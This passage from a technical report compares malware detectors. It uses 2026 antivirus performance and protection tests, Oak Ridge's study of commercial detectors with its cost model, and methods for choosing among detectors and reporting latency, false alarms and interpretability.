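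For files that pass through several stages, the most useful explanation is a short record of each stage's result. It might show that no signature matched, that the trees gave a score of 0.41, and that the emulation network gave 0.93 after the program tried to change other programs' memory. The detector has already computed these results, so storing them takes almost no extra time. Without this record, an engineer might use TreeSHAP to explain the trees' score of 0.41, even though that score didn't decide the verdict.

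The same record helps when the detector misses malware. If the trees passed a file with a score just below δ, engineers can retrain the trees or lower δ. If the emulator failed and the detector let the file through by default, retraining the trees may not help, and engineers should first check the emulator and the policy for handling failures.

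## Measuring the whole product and choosing between detectors

The time a detector takes per file only partly determines the slowdown a user notices. An antivirus product also monitors web traffic, queries its vendor's servers and keeps a record of which files it has already checked. Testing laboratories therefore time everyday tasks on a computer with and without the product installed. In the laboratories' 2026 tests, the products that blocked the most malware did not slow computers down more than the others.

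### How laboratories measure slowdown

AV-Comparatives, a laboratory that compares antivirus products, tested 20 consumer products for its *Performance Test April 2026* (2026). The testers deliberately used a modest computer with an Intel Core i3 processor and 8 gigabytes of memory. They ran six kinds of task on a clean copy of Windows 11: copying files, packing and unpacking archives, installing applications, launching applications, downloading files and browsing websites. They then repeated the tasks with each product installed. They ran every test several times and took the median.

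For each task, the testers graded every product as very fast (15 points), fast (10), mediocre (5) or slow (0). They also ran Procyon, a benchmark of office work in which the computer scores 100 without antivirus. A product can therefore earn at most 6 × 15 + 100 = 190 points, and the published impact scores equal the points it lost:

impact = 190 − task points − Procyon score

McAfee's product had the lowest impact, 190 − 90 − 96.7 = 3.3. Sophos's had the highest, 33.4.

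These scores are not percentages, and they depend heavily on the grades. One step between grades affects the score as much as five points in the benchmark. Malwarebytes had the best Procyon score, 97.4, but an impact of 17.6, mostly because the testers graded it mediocre at launching applications. The grades also depend on how the products compare with each other, so a product's score could change because its competitors improved. All 20 products got the top grade for downloads and browsing, so those two tasks had no effect on the ranking.

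AV-TEST's *Test Modules under Windows* describes a similar method at another laboratory. AV-TEST times five kinds of task on a standard PC and a high-end one, calculates the slowdown relative to identical computers without security software, and awards up to six points. A product can receive all six points and still slow the computer. For example, one product with full points made installing applications 6% slower on the standard PC, where the industry average was 30%.

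### Whether products that detect more are slower

AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) tested the same 20 products on 10,000 malicious files in March. The testers scanned each file with and without an internet connection, then ran any file the scans missed. A product failed only if it neither prevented nor reversed the malware's changes to the system.

The table shows 12 of the products. Its last two columns give AV-TEST's performance points for January and February (AV-TEST, *The best Windows antivirus software for home users*, 2026) and for March and April (Selinger, *The best security solutions for Windows 11*, 2026).

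| Product | Impact (lower is better) | Malicious files missed, of 10,000 | False alarms | AV-TEST points, Jan/Feb | AV-TEST points, Mar/Apr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAfee | 3.3 | 3 | 14 | 6 | 6 |
| Kaspersky | 3.5 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| ESET | 4.2 | 7 | 16 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Trend Micro | 4.7 | 91 | 8 | 6 | |
| AVG | 5.5 | 3 | 9 | 5.5 | 6 |
| Bitdefender | 9.6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Microsoft Defender | 12.9 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
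| Malwarebytes | 17.6 | 41 | 23 | | 6 |
| TotalAV | 18.2 | 2 | 19 | 6 | 6 |
| F-Secure | 18.3 | 2 | 19 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Total Defense | 31.6 | 9 | 4 | | |
| Sophos | 33.4 | 41 | 19 | | |

The 20 products show no sign that better detection requires more computing on the user's machine. The rank correlation between protection and impact is −0.26, so the better products had, if anything, slightly lower impact, but with so few products, a correlation this weak can't be distinguished from no relationship. False alarms barely correlate with impact either, at 0.19.

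The results show that a buyer needn't accept a slow computer to get good protection, since McAfee and Kaspersky had the two lowest impact scores and missed only three files each. Stronger detection may still slow down a given product. Comparing vendors could hide that trade-off, because a vendor with skilled engineers may be good at both detection and speed. Finding it would require testing one product at several settings.

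The laboratories also disagree about which products are light. AV-TEST gave TotalAV full points twice, while AV-Comparatives put it among the heavier products. ESET lost half a point at AV-TEST in both rounds but was the third lightest at AV-Comparatives. Different computers and tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. AV-Comparatives also changes computers between rounds, and used a high-end one for its *Performance Test* (2025) the previous September.

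### What these tests can't show about the model inside

Ten of the 20 products use one of three detection engines, so comparing them can show how much of the slowdown comes from the engine. Impact scores ranged from 17.9 to 18.3 for the three products with Avira's engine and from 5.3 to 5.5 for the three with Avast's. But the four with Bitdefender's engine ranged from 8.5 to 31.6, although they missed similar numbers of files (six to nine each). The rest of the product must account for most of that difference, so a high impact score is not evidence of a slow classifier.

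The detection results don't isolate the classifier either. On average, the products recognised 91.2% of the malware when they scanned it offline and 96.8% online, and they stopped 99.79% once the testers had run the remaining files. Running the files reduced the average number of misses from about 320 to 21. This suggests checks at or after launch add much more to detection in commercial products than emulation did in SLIFER. But AV-Comparatives doesn't separate behaviour monitoring from late verdicts by the vendors' servers, so either could have produced the gain.

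Low false alarm counts have a similar limitation. AV-TEST copied more than 1.5 million harmless applications to each computer, and Selinger reports that 13 of the 14 products flagged only one or two. The other, from EnigmaSoft, raised 15 alarms, blocked two programs and scored 3.5 out of 6. Fifteen alarms in 1.5 million applications is a rate of 0.001%, the strictest that Nguyen and colleagues asked for. Allowlists probably account for much of these low rates, so the rates are weak evidence about the models.

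### The Oak Ridge study

Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, looked more closely at individual detectors in *Beyond the Hype*, a study that first appeared in 2020. In the revised version, Bridges, Oesch and colleagues (2022) complain that commercial tests are so easy that they fail to distinguish between products. In one AV-TEST round from April 2022, 17 of 20 products got full marks for protection.

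The evaluation covered four well-known commercial products, which had to remain anonymous. Two ran on endpoints, one using only signatures and the other only machine learning. The other two used machine learning on separate machines that extracted files from network traffic, one with static analysis and the other with a sandbox. The test set contained 2,554 malicious files and 982 harmless ones. The malicious files included 403 new programs that had never been public and 199 polyglots, which are valid as two file types at once, such as an image and a Java program.

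| Product | Malware caught | New malicious programs caught | Harmless files flagged | Average time to an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint, signatures | 34% | 3.5% | 0% | At most a couple of minutes |
| Endpoint, machine learning | 34% | 49% | 3.0% | At most a couple of minutes |
| Network, static | 55% | 40% | 6.4% | 15 seconds |
| Network, sandbox | 54% | 55% | 0.7% | 17 minutes |

The study's strongest result is that the machine-learning products caught more than ten times as many new programs as the signatures did. The overall catch rates are less informative because they depend on the mix of files. The endpoint model missed every Office, PDF and Java file, but it caught 86% of ordinary 32-bit Windows malware, compared with 51% for the signatures. No product caught any polyglots. None of the products could contact its vendor's servers, a restriction that would have handicapped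 many of those in the 2026 tests.

Bridges and colleagues describe the precision of all four products as nearly perfect, but it is that high mostly because 72% of their test files were malicious. They cite a study of real computers in which 1.16% of files were malicious. At that rate, about 91% of the static network product's alarms would be false. Even for the sandbox product, slightly more than half of the alarms would be false. These estimates may be too pessimistic, because the harmless test files included programs chosen for having confused an earlier detector.

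The sandbox product took 17 minutes partly because the files arrived too quickly, and both network products struggled to decompress them. In a second experiment with updated equipment and more realistic traffic, the median time was 258 seconds for the sandbox product and under a second for the static one.

### Turning misses, false alarms and delay into one cost

To compare the products, Bridges and colleagues estimated what each would cost a network of about 1,000 computers. The total for the first year is

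purchase and setup + running costs + harmless files × average cost of each + malicious files × average cost of each

They assumed 125,000 files a year, of which 1,450 would be malicious. An alarm costs about $70, for an hour of an analyst's time, and cleaning up a confirmed attack costs another $280. A missed attack does $2,000 of damage. If the product detects an attack after t minutes, the damage is

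$2,000 × 2^−(15/t)²

which comes to about $4 after five minutes, $1,000 after 15 and $1,680 after 30.

The signature product caught 34.2% of the malware quickly and missed the rest, so its average cost per malicious file was

0.342 × $350 + 0.658 × $2,000 ≈ $1,436

Multiplied by 1,450 files, that is $2.08 million, nearly all of the product's total.

| Option | First-year cost |
|---|---|
| Perfect detector | $0.55 million |
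| Endpoint, signatures | $2.10 million |
| Network, static | $2.18 million |
| Network, sandbox | $2.28 million |
| Endpoint, machine learning | $2.39 million |
| No detector | $2.94 million |

The ranking is sensitive to the assumed detection times and damage. The sandbox product comes third because most of the damage happens during its 17-minute wait. If every detection took 258 seconds instead, its cost would fall to about $1.71 million, making it the cheapest of the four by far. The 258 seconds is a median, so it can't be assumed for every file, but the change in cost shows how much the result depends on which timing experiment is used in the formula. The static network product also becomes cheaper than the signatures if the assumed damage exceeds about $2,300 per missed attack.

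Bridges and colleagues recommend combining products. They estimate that adding the sandbox product to the signatures would save about $324,000 in the first year, while adding the static product would save about $22,000.

This model includes computing only as the price of licences and equipment. Bridges and colleagues didn't measure how much processor time or memory the endpoint products used, and they call for studies that do. In principle, the cost of slower computers would be easy to add to the model. If 1,000 employees each lost ten seconds a day at $70 an hour, the loss would be about $49,000 over 250 working days, although nobody knows whether ten scattered seconds cost an employer anything. Several of the same researchers later included resource use in the cost model for *AI ATAC 1* (2023), a US Navy competition that tested eight products on about 100,000 files.

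Commercial tests have also become somewhat harder. AV-Comparatives now discards some of the files that every product detects, starting with the oldest, and SE Labs' *Security Evaluation Test Report* (2026) mixes targeted attacks with threats that were live on the internet.

### Three ways to choose a winner

The cost model is a weighted sum: it multiplies each measure by a weight and adds the results. A buyer can instead set hard limits and take the best detector that meets them, or find the Pareto front, which is the set of detectors that no other detector beats on one measure without doing worse on another. The table applies all three methods to four invented detectors. Its weighted sum is the catch rate minus five times the false positive rate (both in percent) minus the latency in seconds.

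| Detector | Catch rate | False positive rate | Latency | Weighted sum | Meets limits of 0.1% and 0.5 s | On the Pareto front |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.05% | 0.05 s | 89.7 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 95% | 0.1% | 0.3 s | 94.2 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 99% | 0.3% | 2 s | 95.5 | No | Yes |
| D | 94% | 0.1% | 0.4 s | 93.1 | Yes | No |

C has the highest weighted sum. Under the hard limits, B is the best choice because it catches the most malware of the three detectors that qualify. If the buyer tightens the latency limit to 0.1 seconds, only A qualifies. The Pareto front excludes only D, because B matches it on false alarms and does better on the other two measures.

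The weighted sum is sensitive to weights that nobody can really justify. If each second of latency subtracts three points instead of one, C drops to 91.5 and B wins. The Pareto front needs no weights, but the buyer still has to choose among the detectors on it, and their number grows as measures are added. If D were the only detector with readable rules, counting interpretability would put it back on the front.

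Tiny differences can also decide which products are on a front. Among the 20 products in the AV-Comparatives tests, only McAfee, Kaspersky and TotalAV are on the front for impact, misses and false alarms. TotalAV is there because it missed two files out of 10,000 and Kaspersky missed three. F-Secure has the same engine, misses and false alarms as TotalAV but isn't on the front, because its impact score is 18.3 instead of 18.2. Repeating the tests could easily reverse either result.

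### Why latency and false alarms need hard limits

A weighted sum lets a high score on one measure make up for a low score on another. That is reasonable when a detector misses a few extra files, but not when it is unusable. EXE-Bench averages four scores, so a detector that took an hour per file could still get 0.75 if its other three scores were perfect.

Delays often matter much more past a certain point. Microsoft Defender holds a file for ten seconds by default while it waits for a cloud verdict, so a verdict after nine seconds can block the file but one after eleven comes too late. Holt and Raff's limit of 100 milliseconds was just as firm, because a slower detector would have fallen further behind with every file.

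Analysts' time also limits how many false alarms an organisation can handle. The static network product in the Oak Ridge study would raise about 7,900 false alarms a year. At an hour each, investigating them would take about four people working full time, yet the product still ranks second among the real products in the cost model. An organisation with one analyst would have to leave most alarms uninvestigated, including some raised by real attacks.

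AV-Comparatives uses limits of this kind. F-Secure and TotalAV blocked the most malware in its March test but did not receive the top award because each raised 19 false alarms. Fortect, which uses the same engine, missed three more files but raised ten false alarms and received the award. According to a notice reposted on the forum Geeks for your information, certification for business products in July 2026 required at least 90% protection in two tests, no false alarms on common business software and an impact score below 40.

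A hard limit can be arbitrary for detectors close to it. AV-Comparatives counts 10 false alarms as "few" and 11 as "many", though chance could produce that difference. A buyer should therefore derive the limits from the job, such as the number of alarms that staff can handle in a day, and check whether a slightly different limit would change the choice. Once the detectors that miss the limits are excluded, using a weighted sum or a Pareto front is much less likely to lead to a useless choice. Ponte and colleagues' recommendations for OBELISK follow much the same approach, starting from the resource that a vendor lacks.

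### Whether interpretability can be a number

The student project *On the interplay between performance, efficiency and interpretability of Machine Learning* compares 17 kinds of model on 20,000 files from the 2018 EMBER collection and tries to plot accuracy, time and interpretability on one chart. The models include single decision trees, boosted trees, neural networks, a rule learner called Skope Rules, and GPLearn, which evolves formulas.

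The project's software records six measures of accuracy, training and prediction times, and the model's size in memory. It doesn't record interpretability, which appears only in the plotting step, and the documentation gives no rule for scoring it. The interpretability scores may simply reflect a judgement about each type of model, for example that trees are readable and neural networks are not.

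Scoring interpretability by model type would be a poor measure of how readable a particular model is. A decision tree with five leaves would get the same score as one with 5,000, although a person can read only the first. The project's search for the best decision tree could produce a very large one, because it includes trees with no depth limit. Even a short rule may be hard to interpret if it refers to one of EMBER's hashed slots.

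Arithmetic with such scores causes another problem. Suppose a rule set is 90% accurate and boosted trees are 96% accurate, and a panel grades their interpretability as 3 and 2 out of 5. If the overall score is the accuracy in percent plus five points per grade, the rule set gets 105 and the trees get 106. If the panel gives 4 and 2 instead, it still ranks the rule set as more interpretable, but the rule set now wins overall by 110 to 106. The result therefore depends on the size of the gap between the grades, which is arbitrary because the grades express only an order.

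Several quantities would mean more than a grade, but each covers only one kind of interpretability:

- For a readable model, the number of conditions behind one verdict and in the whole model.
- For a post-hoc explanation, its faithfulness in a feature-removal test and its stability between runs.
- For a report to analysts, how often they reach the right decision with it and how long they take.

A detector can do well on one measure of interpretability and badly on another. DREBIN gave short, faithful explanations, but its model had more than a million weights. A chart should therefore show these measures separately. If a job requires a readable model, it is better to treat that as another hard limit than to include readability in a score where extra accuracy can outweigh it.

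The project's prediction times also exclude feature extraction, because timing starts from stored features. The project merges and shuffles EMBER's original training and test files, so its test doesn't show how well a model handles malware newer than its training data.

### What a fair report must state

Buyers and researchers can compare two detectors only if they know how someone obtained the figures.

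| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Hardware | A graphics card or a server with many cores can make a model look much faster than it would be on a laptop |
| File sizes and types | Larger files take longer to parse and search, and a model may ignore some types entirely |
| Cold or warm start | A first check has to load the model and can't reuse earlier results |
| 99th-percentile latency | An average hides the slowest files |
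| False positive rate | A catch rate means little without it |
| Explanation time | It can be far longer than the time for the verdict |
| Age of the test data | Detectors do worse on files newer than their training data |

The difference between a cold and a warm start can be large. In the April test, AV-Comparatives graded seven of the 20 products as very fast on an application's first launch, and 16 on later launches. Only the later launches count towards the impact score, because users open the same applications repeatedly. Gray (2026), in *How We Test Antivirus Software*, states the test computer's processor, memory and free disk space, but runs a full scan before any timed one because the first scan isn't representative. Leaving out the first scan is reasonable for measuring everyday use, but new customers have to wait for it too, so a report should give both times.

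The 99th percentile is the time within which 99% of checks finish. If 980 files take 0.05 seconds each and 20 take 8 seconds, the 99th percentile is 8 seconds, although the median is only 0.05 seconds and the mean 0.21. A user who opens 100 files from this mix can expect to wait 8 seconds about twice. Files that the detector fails to finish checking should count at the full time limit, because leaving them out would make a detector look faster when it fails on difficult files.

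A false positive rate should be reported with the number of harmless files tested, and the detection threshold should be fixed before the test. If a detector raises no false alarms on n harmless files, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Supporting a claim of 0.1% therefore takes at least 3,000 harmless files, and a claim of 0.001% takes at least 300,000. AV-Comparatives lists the number of false alarms in its March report but not the number of harmless files tested, so readers can rank the products by false alarms but can't calculate their rates.

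A report should include in explanation time everything an analyst has to wait for, such as sampling background files or running a language model, and should name the explanation method and its settings. Neither AV-Comparatives nor AV-TEST times explanations. The report should also give the dates of the training and test files to show how old the data is.
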